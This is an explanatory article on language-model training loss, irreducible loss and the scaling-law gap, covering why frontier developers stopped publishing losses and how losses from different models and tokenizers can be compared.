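# Unpublished training losses and how far frontier language models are from irreducible loss

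## Loss, irreducible loss and the gap between them

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to everything that could come next in a text. Developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the program) so that it gives more probability to what the writers wrote. A model's loss is the usual measure of how badly it predicts. Loss falls as developers add parameters, text and computing power, but it cannot reach zero, because nobody can predict every word a writer will choose. The level at which it would stop falling is the irreducible loss, or floor. The model's loss minus the floor is the reducible loss, or gap, which people often treat as a measure of how much further scaling can help. Outsiders cannot look up the gap for most frontier models (the most capable of their day), because the developers do not publish a usable final loss.

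### Scoring a prediction

A program called the tokenizer, separate from the model, splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far (the context), the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss on the token that does come next is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

Suppose a text continues with two tokens, and the model had given the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.25. With logarithms to base 2 the losses are 1 bit and 2 bits, an average of 1.5 bits per token. Natural logarithms give the same quantities in nats: 0.69 and 1.39, an average of 1.04. Had the model been certain of both tokens, and right, it would have scored zero. The average over a long text is the cross-entropy, and this is what "loss" means from here on:

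L = −(1/T) × Σ log q(next token | context), summed over the T tokens of the text, where q is the model's probability.

A model that assigned equal probability to every token in a GPT-3-sized vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would have a loss of nearly 16 bits per token. Using only how common each token is would lower the loss to about 11 bits, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. The trained models below have losses between roughly 3 and 5 bits per token, or 2 and 3.5 nats.

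Training loss is the loss on the text a model learns from, and held-out loss is the loss on text the developers kept back. Often the corpus is so large that the model sees each text only once or a few times, and the two losses then end up almost equal, as Arora and Goyal (2023) point out in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. The final loss is the loss at the end of pretraining, the long phase of next-token prediction that produces a base model. The losses discussed here come before post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant.

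### Why the loss has a floor

Suppose that half of all writers would continue "She put the book on the" with "table", a quarter with "shelf" and a quarter with "desk". The best possible predictor gives exactly those probabilities. Its average loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits, which is the entropy of the next token. No predictor can do better, because the writers themselves differ. A model that gives 0.5 to "desk" and 0.25 to each of the others has an average loss of 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 bits. Its wrong probabilities add 0.25 bits, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the model's.

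The same split holds for any model and any text. Write p for the true probabilities and q for the model's, and average over contexts:

expected loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the divergence. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) identifies the first term as the irreducible loss and the second as the reducible loss. Training changes q, which does not appear in the first term, so it can lower the loss only by reducing the second. The second term is never negative and reaches zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones in every context.

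Part of that second term, the gap, is missing understanding. Arora and Goyal illustrate this with a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader has no doubt about who feared violence, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model split evenly between councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it reducible. A model can have a gap without being overconfident. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe a model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall frequency of each token. When it gives a token 5 percent, that token does come 5 percent of the time, so the model is calibrated, but it uses none of the information in the context. For a calibrated model, the gap equals the information about the next token that the context contains and the model fails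 to use. Pretrained models seem to come close to being calibrated. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 open-weight checkpoints (models, or stages of models, that anyone can download), the held-out loss fell by less than 0.34 percent.

Anyone with the model and some text can measure the total loss, but they can't tell from the same text how much of it is irreducible. A long context normally occurs only once, and its single continuation doesn't show how other writers would have continued it. Arora and Goyal say that the reducible part can't be computed from the corpus alone, and they think estimating it requires human judgement about how open each continuation was. The other approach is to infer the irreducible loss from how loss falls as models grow.

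### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall, and the early ones did not include a minimum loss above zero. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that loss followed a simple power law in the number of parameters, with each doubling multiplying the loss by about 0.95. Extended indefinitely, such a curve approaches zero. They saw no flattening in their data but noted that it had to happen eventually, "since natural language has non-zero entropy".

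Later the same year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added a constant to the power law. They called the constant the irreducible loss and the power-law term the reducible loss. Treating the constant as the entropy of the data requires assuming, as they stated, that a transformer (the network design behind nearly all large language models) could reproduce the true distribution exactly with unlimited data and then unlimited size. They fitted the constant for images, video and mathematics problems, but could not yet get a meaningful value for language, even with data from the largest models.

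Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did fit one. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and described the final losses with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the final loss, in nats per token.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
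- E is the irreducible loss.
- A and α set how large the penalty for a finite model is, and how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B and β do the same for a finite amount of training text.

The formula comes from splitting the loss into three parts. The first is E, the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. The second is how much worse the best transformer with N parameters does than the ideal predictor. The third is how much worse the transformer that developers actually get, after one pass over D tokens, does than the best one of its size. Hoffmann and colleagues expected, from theory on simpler cases, that the second and third parts would shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of N and of D, respectively. The fitted exponents were 0.34 for N and 0.28 for D, lower than the one half they expected. With an exponent of 0.34, halving the second part takes nearly eight times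 the parameters, instead of four times.

Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still describes the approach as widely used. The table below applies the formula with constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a refit by the research organisation Epoch AI of data recovered from one of the original plots: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658. Each row has 20 training tokens per parameter, which is about the optimal ratio under this fit. Compute is in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and uses the standard approximation, 6 × N × D.

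| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss (nats per token) | Gap (L − E) | Gap as share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10^18 | 3.44 | 1.62 | 47% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.53 | 0.71 | 28% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.13 | 0.31 | 15% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.96 | 0.14 | 7% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.88 | 0.06 | 3% |

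Each row uses a hundred times as much compute as the one above it. The first such step lowers the loss by 0.91 nats and the last by 0.08. That last step reduces the loss by only 4 percent, but like every other step it removes a little over half of the remaining gap. Arora and Goyal think that looking at the total loss misleads people, who wonder how such tiny changes can accompany large changes in behaviour and forget that most of the loss is entropy.

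Scaling only one of the two quantities does not lead to the floor. On these constants a 10-billion-parameter model with unlimited text would stop at 1.98, because its size penalty of 0.16 stays. When both grow, the curve flattens at E. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* makes the contrast with the earlier law plain by rewriting the original Chinchilla fit as a function of compute alone: both penalties fade and the curve levels off at 1.69. (The original fit and the refit disagree about the floor, even though they describe the same experiments.)

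The lower rows are less reliable than the upper ones because the largest models in the experiments had about 16 billion parameters, and everything beyond that is extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on the original data by fitting it to runs that used less compute and predicting the losses of runs that used more. The predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew. The formula is also less informative near the irreducible loss. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes among its own limitations that, at large enough compute budgets, E makes up nearly the whole predicted loss and every way of dividing the compute between model size and data looks equally good.

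### Why people want the gap

Kaplan and colleagues argued for tracking the gap between a model's loss and the irreducible loss, rather than the loss itself. If a string of random tokens were appended to every text, the irreducible loss and every model's loss would rise by the same constant, but no model would have become worse. The gap is therefore the more meaningful number, and a small decrease in it might go with a large improvement in quality.

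The practical interest is in forecasting. A large gap seems to promise gains from further scaling, and a small one seems to promise few. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the writer Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that progress so far was not even halfway in terms of loss. GPT-3 had gained striking abilities on the way down, and Gwern asked what else would emerge if the loss fell by another third or half. The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, laid out the reasoning behind such hopes in four steps:

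1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss may go on falling all the way to the entropy of text.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of human abilities.
4. The abilities arrive early enough on the way down to matter.

nost accepted the first three steps and doubted the fourth, since the abilities people care about might all sit in the last tiny sliver above the floor. In that case a small gap would hide most of what scaling has to offer. Henighan and colleagues also warned against equating a nearby floor with diminishing returns.

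Demand for the number rose again in late 2024. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed press reports that recent large training runs at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had disappointed the companies. Those reports covered quality and timetables, so readers could not tell whether the loss had stopped following the predicted curve, or had followed it but improved the models less than the companies hoped. The newsletter AI Snake Oil argued more generally that a trendline gives no sign that it is about to plateau, so scaling might have a couple of orders of magnitude left, or none. Knowing the gap to irreducible loss looks like a solution, because it would show how far the loss could still fall without relying on a trendline.

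From here it is a short way to a common-sense claim about secrecy, which has three links:

1. Frontier developers do not publish L, the final loss.
2. Without L, nobody outside can compute L − E.
3. Without L − E, nobody outside can judge the room left for scaling.

Each link could fail separately. The first can be checked against the public record, and is too strong if enough developers have published losses or released base models on which anyone can measure them. The second fails if outsiders can estimate a missing loss well enough from other facts, such as a model's size and training data. The third depends on whether the gap corresponds to anything users would notice. In this chain the missing L is the only obstacle, but calculating the gap also requires E, which a developer would not reveal even by publishing every loss it had recorded.

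## What developers have published, and why most stopped

Developers of large language models used to publish losses routinely, as in the reports on GPT-3 in 2020, Chinchilla in 2022 and Meta's LLaMA in 2023. However, the losses were not always given as numbers. In one Chinchilla plot, each dot is a training run whose position shows the model's size and compute, and only the dot's colour shows the loss. Besiroglu and colleagues had to convert the colours back into losses before they could refit the scaling law.

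Meta's first LLaMA report also disclosed more about other parts of the work than its later reports did. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited what developers had documented about the pretraining of 41 open models, using 24 yes-or-no criteria. LLaMA met 10 of them, Llama 2 met 6 and Llama 3.1 met 8. The first report listed its data sources and the share of each, and the next two have no equivalent list. Disclosure declined faster among closed models, most clearly in the GPT-4 report, published the same year as LLaMA.

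### The GPT-4 loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, its training compute and how the company built the dataset, but it does report GPT-4's final loss. A training run of that size is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI wanted training methods whose results on small models would carry over to large ones, and it used the final loss to test whether they did.

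The company took smaller models, trained by the same methods with about 10,000 times less compute, and fitted their final losses with the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. This is the power law plus a constant that Henighan and colleagues had used. OpenAI made its prediction for GPT-4 shortly after the run started, without looking at any partial results, and reports that the final loss matched it closely. The plot has one point for each model and a dotted line for the fit. By eye, GPT-4's point lies a little above 1 bit per word.

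OpenAI measured these losses on code from its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training set. It chose the codebase for its size and convenience, and it used loss because loss is less noisy than other measures when models differ greatly in compute.

Neither the plot nor the passage describing it gives values for a, b or c. This kind of fit requires an estimate of the floor, c, so in 2023 OpenAI had numbers for both L and E, at least for one body of text.

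Anyone could also roughly estimate GPT-4's gap by reading the points off the plot and repeating the fit. OpenAI scaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 equals 1. Putting C = 1 into the formula gives L = a + c, so with this scaling, a is GPT-4's predicted gap. The scaling doesn't prevent the fit, because changing the unit of compute changes a but not b or c. The estimate would be in bits per word, on code that nobody outside OpenAI can see.

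Such a number can't be compared with another developer's loss, because nobody else can score a model on the same code, and code is generally much easier to predict than prose. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model, plots held-out loss on code against loss on web pages for 183 small models the company trained on 61 mixtures of text. The code axis runs from 1.0 to 2.75, and the web axis from 2.25 to 4.25. Loss can also differ between two codebases if one is more repetitive.

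Another unknown is the average number of bytes in a word, which is needed to convert bits per word into bits per byte. OpenAI's account of the plot does not give it or define what counts as a word of code. A loss of 1.2 bits per word would be 0.30 bits per byte if words averaged four bytes, and 0.15 if they averaged eight. Microsoft AI's base model, from three years later, has a loss of 0.244 bits per byte on Microsoft AI's own code. GPT-4 would look clearly worse than that model under the first assumption and clearly better under the second, and either comparison would still ignore the difference between the codebases.

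### What OpenAI staff said about GPT-4.5

OpenAI continued to judge its models this way. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* summarises a recorded conversation from April 2025 in which staff who had built GPT-4.5 described how they measured progress. They had moved away from public benchmarks towards held-out internal text such as the monorepo, the single repository that holds the company's code. Their core metric was loss on that text, particularly expressed as perplexity, the exponential of the loss. They explained that a model trained on much of the internet has often seen the public test questions or close variants of them, so a better benchmark score may only reflect memorisation.

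Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes on the same conversation, quotes one speaker as saying that the results of scaling studies are "very dependent on the metric that you choose". The staff also insisted that the held-out text should not appear in the training set to any degree. The notes record no loss value.

On the day OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in an interview that the model's performance matched a projection from all of OpenAI's earlier models, and that the returns from scaling had not begun to tail off (Kantrowitz, 2025, *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead*). Chen did not specify whether "performance" meant loss. If it did, an outsider would need the loss, the fitted curve and the compute to check the claim. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the model's parameter count,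 architecture, training data or training methods.

Even if Chen's answer is entirely correct, it doesn't establish how far GPT-4.5 was from irreducible loss. If the model was on the fitted curve, that rules out a breakdown in scaling, which was one of the worries in late 2024. But the remaining distance depends on where along the curve the model sits, and a model can be on the curve where it is still steep or where it has almost flattened out.

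### Developers whose losses are public

Microsoft AI published far more about its loss in June 2026 than OpenAI had in 2023. MAI-Base-1, the base model for MAI-Thinking-1, has 962 billion parameters, about 35 billion of them active per token. Microsoft AI trained it on 30 trillion tokens and published the entire unsmoothed training-loss curve, including several early spikes. The run took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which readers can calculate from the active parameters and the token count.

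The curve is still an awkward starting point for calculating a gap. The text beside it does not state the final value, and several features of the run make that value hard to interpret:

- Code made up 54.6 percent of the training tokens. This pulls the average loss down compared with a model that trains mostly on web pages.
- The model saw some of the text repeatedly, with an average of 2.2 passes over the code and 5.3 over the mathematics. Such repetition tends to push the training loss below the held-out loss.
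- Microsoft AI used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training. That normally makes the training loss higher than the loss of the same model in use.
- After the 30 trillion tokens came another 3.55 trillion, with a different mixture of text and a context length that rose from 16,384 tokens to 262,144. The end of the curve is therefore not the loss of the finished base model.

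The held-out losses are easier to use. Microsoft AI reports them in bits per byte on four private test sets. MAI-Base-1's losses are 0.2441 on code, 0.4421 on questions and answers, 0.3978 on science and engineering, and 0.3844 on mathematics. Microsoft AI also tested several open-weight models on the same sets, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest loss on all four. Microsoft AI left out models available only through an API (an interface for sending text to a model on the developer's servers) because most APIs do not allow this kind of scoring.

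Comparing two models' losses on the same text shows how much closer one is to the irreducible loss, E. E is a property of the text, so it is the same for every model that predicts that text from the same context, and it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. On Microsoft AI's code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 0.004 bits per byte closer to E than MAI-Base-1. The comparison cannot show whether that is a small part of the remaining distance or most of it, because that depends on the value of E.

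The four losses are also only a selection, since Microsoft AI tracks nearly 40 private test sets. It divides the loss on each by that of an in-house reference model, then combines the results into a weighted average. Coding gets half the weight, science and mathematics 17.5 percent each, general knowledge 10 percent and other languages 5 percent. The company tries to lower this composite score when it chooses training data. Even the developer of a modern base model may therefore have no single answer to what the model's loss is.

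Other developers release the model and leave outsiders to measure its loss. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, offer base models for download, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used those files to measure the losses of Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on recent text. Because an outsider chooses the text and the unit, such measurements are better for comparing models than numbers that each developer chose for itself. Downloadable weights alone do not allow outsiders to measure loss on the training text, and none of the 27 open-weight releases in Islam and Zaman's audit provided the training code or enough information to replicate the data.

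Fully open developers provide both. They include the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models, and the Marin project, whose retrospectives on its 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models are detailed enough that Islam and Zaman treated them as technical reports. All 14 fully open releases in the audit met the criteria for training code and for replicable data. With the code, data and weights, outsiders can track a model's loss on its own training material. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) did so with OLMo 2 on C4, a public collection of web text that makes up a substantial part of the model's training data, and found that the loss fell steeply at first and then slowly flattened.

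The OLMo project has also published work on irreducible loss. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares transformers with hybrids, which combine transformer layers with layers of another kind, and examines whether this choice changes the irreducible loss estimated by a scaling law. The experiments gave no clear evidence that it does, but more precise fits could change that conclusion, so the estimate may depend partly on the model family as well as on the text.

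| Developer | Model | How outsiders get a loss | On what text | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Chinchilla experiments (2022) | From the colours of a plot | Training text | Nats per token |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (2023) | From a point on a plot | OpenAI's internal codebase | Bits per word |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (2025) | Staff described the measure; the notes on their talk give no value | Internal held-out text, including the codebase | Perplexity |
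| Microsoft AI | MAI-Base-1 (2026) | From a training curve and printed held-out losses | Training text; four private test sets | Bits per byte for the test sets |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, Kimi-K2-Base | By running the downloadable model | Any text the outsider has | Any |
| Allen Institute for AI, Marin project | OLMo 2 and 3, Marin 8B and 32B | By running the downloadable model | Any text, including the training data | Any |

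The claim that frontier developers do not publish their losses therefore applies mainly to models that customers can use only through an API. In 2025 those included the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Outsiders generally can't measure the unpublished losses of such models themselves.

### Stated reasons and likely ones

The GPT-4 report withheld details of architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI said it would share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Loss is not on the list of withheld details, although the list ends with an open-ended "or similar", and the report plots GPT-4's loss shortly afterwards.

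Microsoft AI cites privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons for not naming all its datasets and data providers. These reasons again concern the inputs to training, and the same document again includes losses. Neither company has explained why a developer would withhold the loss itself, so the explanations that follow are inferences about motive.

One is that loss reveals efficiency. Microsoft AI uses the calculation internally to decide whether a new design is worth adopting. It fits a scaling law L = AC^(−α) + E to a baseline series of models. When a new model reaches a loss L′ with compute C′, the company solves the law for the compute that the baseline would have needed, and divides:

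efficiency gain = (A / (L′ − E))^(1/α) / C′

A competitor could do the same with a published loss. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP ends at about 1.96 nats per token. If a developer announced that it had reached 1.96 on the same text with a tenth of that compute, it would reveal that its methods were ten times as efficient as the baseline. The GPT-4 plot fits this explanation well, since OpenAI showed the loss but gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the calculation requires the absolute figure, C′.

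However, the secret would be harder to extract than the formula suggests, because the gap, L′ − E, has a large exponent. Under the refit, α is about 0.18 for compute, so a 10 percent error in the gap changes the efficiency figure by a factor of about 1.7. At a loss of 1.96, that error is only 0.014 nats. A rival would need the same text and a very good estimate of the floor. Developers can protect themselves more easily by withholding the compute, and hardly any documentation gives it in full. Only 2 of the 41 releases in Islam and Zaman's audit, all of them open models, met the criterion for disclosing the compute of the final training run.

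Developers may also withhold the number because it would mean nothing to outsiders. Microsoft AI found copies of public tests throughout the code-sharing site GitHub, often with solutions, and its filters catch many of them but not all. It built private test sets for that reason, much as OpenAI relied on its own codebase. If either company published its test text so that others could check the loss, copies would soon end up in training data. The text has to stay secret for the loss to be trustworthy, which prevents anyone else from using the figure. This explains why a developer might not bother to publish the loss it cares about most, but not why developers don't also score their models on some shared text too recent for any of them to have trained on, which would take very little effort.

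The growing importance of post-training is a third possible explanation. Epoch AI argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that until about September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could use them to cut pretraining compute about tenfold and get the same performance, and thinks this is why OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5's base model may well have had a higher loss than GPT-4.5's, and a company has little reason to publish a higher loss for a better product.

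One of Microsoft AI's training choices also supports this. Developers normally reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) towards the end of a run, commonly to a hundredth of its peak. Microsoft AI stopped at a tenth because the model then did better after reinforcement learning. Reducing the rate further usually lowers the pretraining loss, so the company seems to have accepted a slightly higher loss in exchange for a better final model. But post-training cannot explain why developers first stopped publishing losses. OpenAI published the GPT-4 report in March 2023, a year and a half before the methods that Epoch AI describes.

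Competition over compute and methods seems the best explanation for the change in 2023, and the other two explanations help to explain why developers have kept withholding losses since. All three make it likely that withholding the loss was mostly a by-product of decisions to hide compute, data and test text. Without those details, readers lack the context to interpret a loss, so publishing it does little for the developer or anyone else.

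### What disclosure schemes ask for

Outside pressure has not focused on loss either. The best-known measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged about 40 points, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. xAI, included for the first time, tied for last with 14 points.

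Part of the fall comes from a change in the test. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter. But part of it comes from developers disclosing less. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024, at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but not in 2025.

The 24 criteria in Islam and Zaman's audit are the index's own indicators on pretraining. They cover how the developer acquired and processed its data, the data's size and make-up, compute, training stages and objectives, code, reliance on other models, and overlap between training and test data. None requires a developer to report a loss, so a company could meet all 24 without publishing one and would get no credit for publishing its loss on a common text.

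As a result, scores on these criteria are a poor guide to whose loss is available. DeepSeek's score in the audit fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases, yet anyone can still measure the loss of its base models. Microsoft was one of the companies that declined to take part in the 2025 index, six months before Microsoft AI printed its training curve. (The companies that declined gave various reasons. One did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said that its team was too busy.)

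The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not seem to have made companies noticeably more open about training. Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed it scored slightly higher than those that did not, but most of the difference came from information about how people may use the models, such as usage policies.

A rule requiring developers to publish their final loss would be useful only if it specified the test text, the unit and the context length, and ensured that no developer had trained on that text. Otherwise, OpenAI could have met it in 2023 with the GPT-4 plot, and Microsoft AI could meet it with a curve averaged over a private data mixture that is mostly code.

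## Putting losses from different models on one scale

To subtract a floor from a loss, or one model's loss from another's, an outsider needs both numbers to be for the same text and in the same unit, which published losses rarely are. An outsider can convert the units with arithmetic, but removing differences in text or context usually requires running the models again on a common text.

### From nats per token to bits per byte

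A tokenizer that splits text into longer tokens gives the model fewer predictions to make, and each one is harder. The loss per token goes up even if the model assigns the text as a whole exactly the same probability. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) bases its conversion between units on the observation that a text contains the same amount of information however one segments it. The remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes, which does not depend on the tokenizer:

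bits per byte = nats per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Dividing a loss in nats by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses this conversion on 18,523 held-out documents, including Wikipedia articles, Reddit threads and code.

The original Chinchilla floor of 1.69 nats per token converts to 1.69 / (0.693 × 4.0) = 0.61 bits per byte if the tokens average 4.0 bytes, and to 0.51 if they average 4.8. The assumption about the tokenizer alone changes the result by 0.10 bits per byte. On web text from August 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured losses equivalent to 0.57 bits per byte for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and 0.48 for the much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, so a wrong guess about bytes per token could hide the whole difference between them.

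Bytes per token also depends on the text, so a tokenizer has no single ratio. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' token and byte counts for 96 web documents give about 4.70 bytes per token for the open-weight Pythia models, 4.79 for Qwen and 4.92 for the Marin project's Delphi models. The same tokenizers would have different ratios on code or Hindi. It is safest to run the tokenizer on the scored text and count the tokens and bytes.

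Many papers report perplexity instead of loss. The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, so a perplexity of 5.42 per token equals a loss of 1.69 nats per token. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) also defines word-level and byte-level perplexity, which divide the total loss by the number of words or bytes before taking the exponential. Word-level perplexity needs an agreed definition of a word. For PG-19, a test set of books, researchers use a fixed count of 6,966,499 words, according to *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022).

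### What the tokenizer still changes

Even in bits per byte, models with different tokenizers have different losses before training. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) measured the loss of untrained models, which spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary raises such a model's loss per token and splits the text into fewer tokens, but the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the loss in bits per byte was lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, two published tokenizers differed by 0.88 bits per byte because one of them allows tokens to run across the breaks between words. Designers build tokenizers from frequent sequences of characters, so even an untrained model favours common text.

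This head start does not spoil the calculation of a gap. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score can have all of the following properties:

- Only the true probabilities get the best expected score.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, whatever their tokenizers.
- Untrained models tie.

Bits per byte has the first two of these properties but not the third. Those two are enough for subtracting the irreducible loss from a model's loss, because together they make the irreducible loss a fixed property of the text. The tokenizer then counts as part of the model, as *Block-Recurrent Transformers* recommends, and a better tokenizer is one legitimate way to get closer to the irreducible loss.

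A lower loss that comes from the tokenizer may not make the model more useful. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 versions of one network, each trained on the same documents with a different tokenizer. Bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks barely predicted the scores on them, with correlations between +0.02 and −0.30 (a strong link would be close to −1). The scores varied little more between tokenizers than they would between repeated runs, which weakens any correlation. On multiple-choice questions, they also found that most of the difference in loss came from the total probability a model gave the offered answers, while accuracy depends only on how the model divides that probability among them.

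Some researchers prefer a different correction, which subtracts the loss of a baseline predictor that uses only token frequencies. Tao and colleagues defended it by citing a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that this correlation came almost entirely from mixing small and large models, and that it was 0.057 when model size was held constant. The baseline also differs between tokenizers, so no single floor applies to the corrected loss.

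One small bias remains, which makes reported losses slightly too high. A sentence can correspond to several token sequences, but evaluators score only the one that the tokenizer produces. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) points out that the probability on the other sequences is lost, and that adding it all up is not feasible.

### The text and the context

Changing the text can change a loss more than changing the model does. For versions of Microsoft's Phi-3-14B, *zip2zip* (2025) reports byte-level perplexities from 1.47 on Wikipedia articles (0.56 bits per byte) to 1.82 or more on multilingual web pages (at least 0.86 bits per byte). The amount of text in a byte also varies by language, since the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Russian letter and three for most Chinese characters.

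"Code" is also too broad a description, because loss can differ widely between programming languages. On the test code in *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark for writing software tests, perplexity was between 3.5 and 6.1 for Go, Rust, PHP and Julia and between 27 and 33 for Ruby. This corresponds to a loss of at most 1.8 nats per token for the first four languages and at least 3.3 for Ruby.

Subtracting a web-text floor from a loss on predictable code makes the gap too small. With poetry, the gap would probably be too large, because poets avoid the expected word. A mismatched floor sometimes produces a negative gap, which is impossible. At 4.8 bytes per token, the Chinchilla floor is 0.51 bits per byte, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a loss of 0.48 on the August 2026 web text, so that floor must be too high for that text.

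Loss keeps falling as a model sees more preceding text, so measuring it with a short context makes it too high. The gap to the irreducible loss is then too large if the estimate of irreducible loss assumes a longer context. The stated maximum context can also mislead, because most tokens are scored with less. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues let each model process up to 1,024 tokens of a document and used the first 64 only as context. In a full-length document, the scored tokens had between 64 and 1,023 tokens before them, an average of about 544. An evaluator can check whether a context was too short by keeping the scored passage fixed, lengthening the text before it, and seeing whether the loss falls.

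Even rankings can depend on these choices. On the August 2026 text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a lower loss than Kimi-K2-Base (0.481 versus 0.491 bits per byte). Under the 512-byte context limit that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used for their character-level models, Kimi-K2-Base has the lower loss (0.638 versus 0.682). Those experiments also mostly used a different text, educational web pages, so the context limit may not fully explain the reversal.

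### Training loss and leaked test text

As with MAI-Base-1, repeated text can make a training loss too low, and dropout can make it too high. Averaging the loss over a stretch of training in which the model was still improving also makes it too high. The error can be measured by scoring the finished checkpoint on fresh text from the same sources, with dropout off, and comparing the result with the training loss.

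Held-out loss avoids these problems only if the text stayed out of training. If copies leaked in, the loss is too low and the gap looks too small. Even one copy can be enough to distort results. In *Hubble* (2025), models trained on 100 billion tokens did better on three benchmarks after seeing the test items once, but with small exceptions they did no better on items they had not seen. Leaks can be accidental, since several tests reuse text from the open web. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, suggests that many pages from the how-to site WikiHow are probably in web-crawled training sets, and notes that outsiders can't tell whether developers with closed data trained on a well-known corpus of books.

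The typical symptom is that a model does much worse on text written after its training data ends than on older text. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) compared Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2 on text from different months. The two did about equally well on text from October 2017 to January 2020, which both training periods cover. LLaMA's results worsened sharply on text from after its cutoff, while Llama 2's held up until its own cutoff in September 2022. *Dated Data* (2024) found that perplexity also rose for New York Times articles published in early 2020, the date of the last web crawl in the Pile, a public training set.

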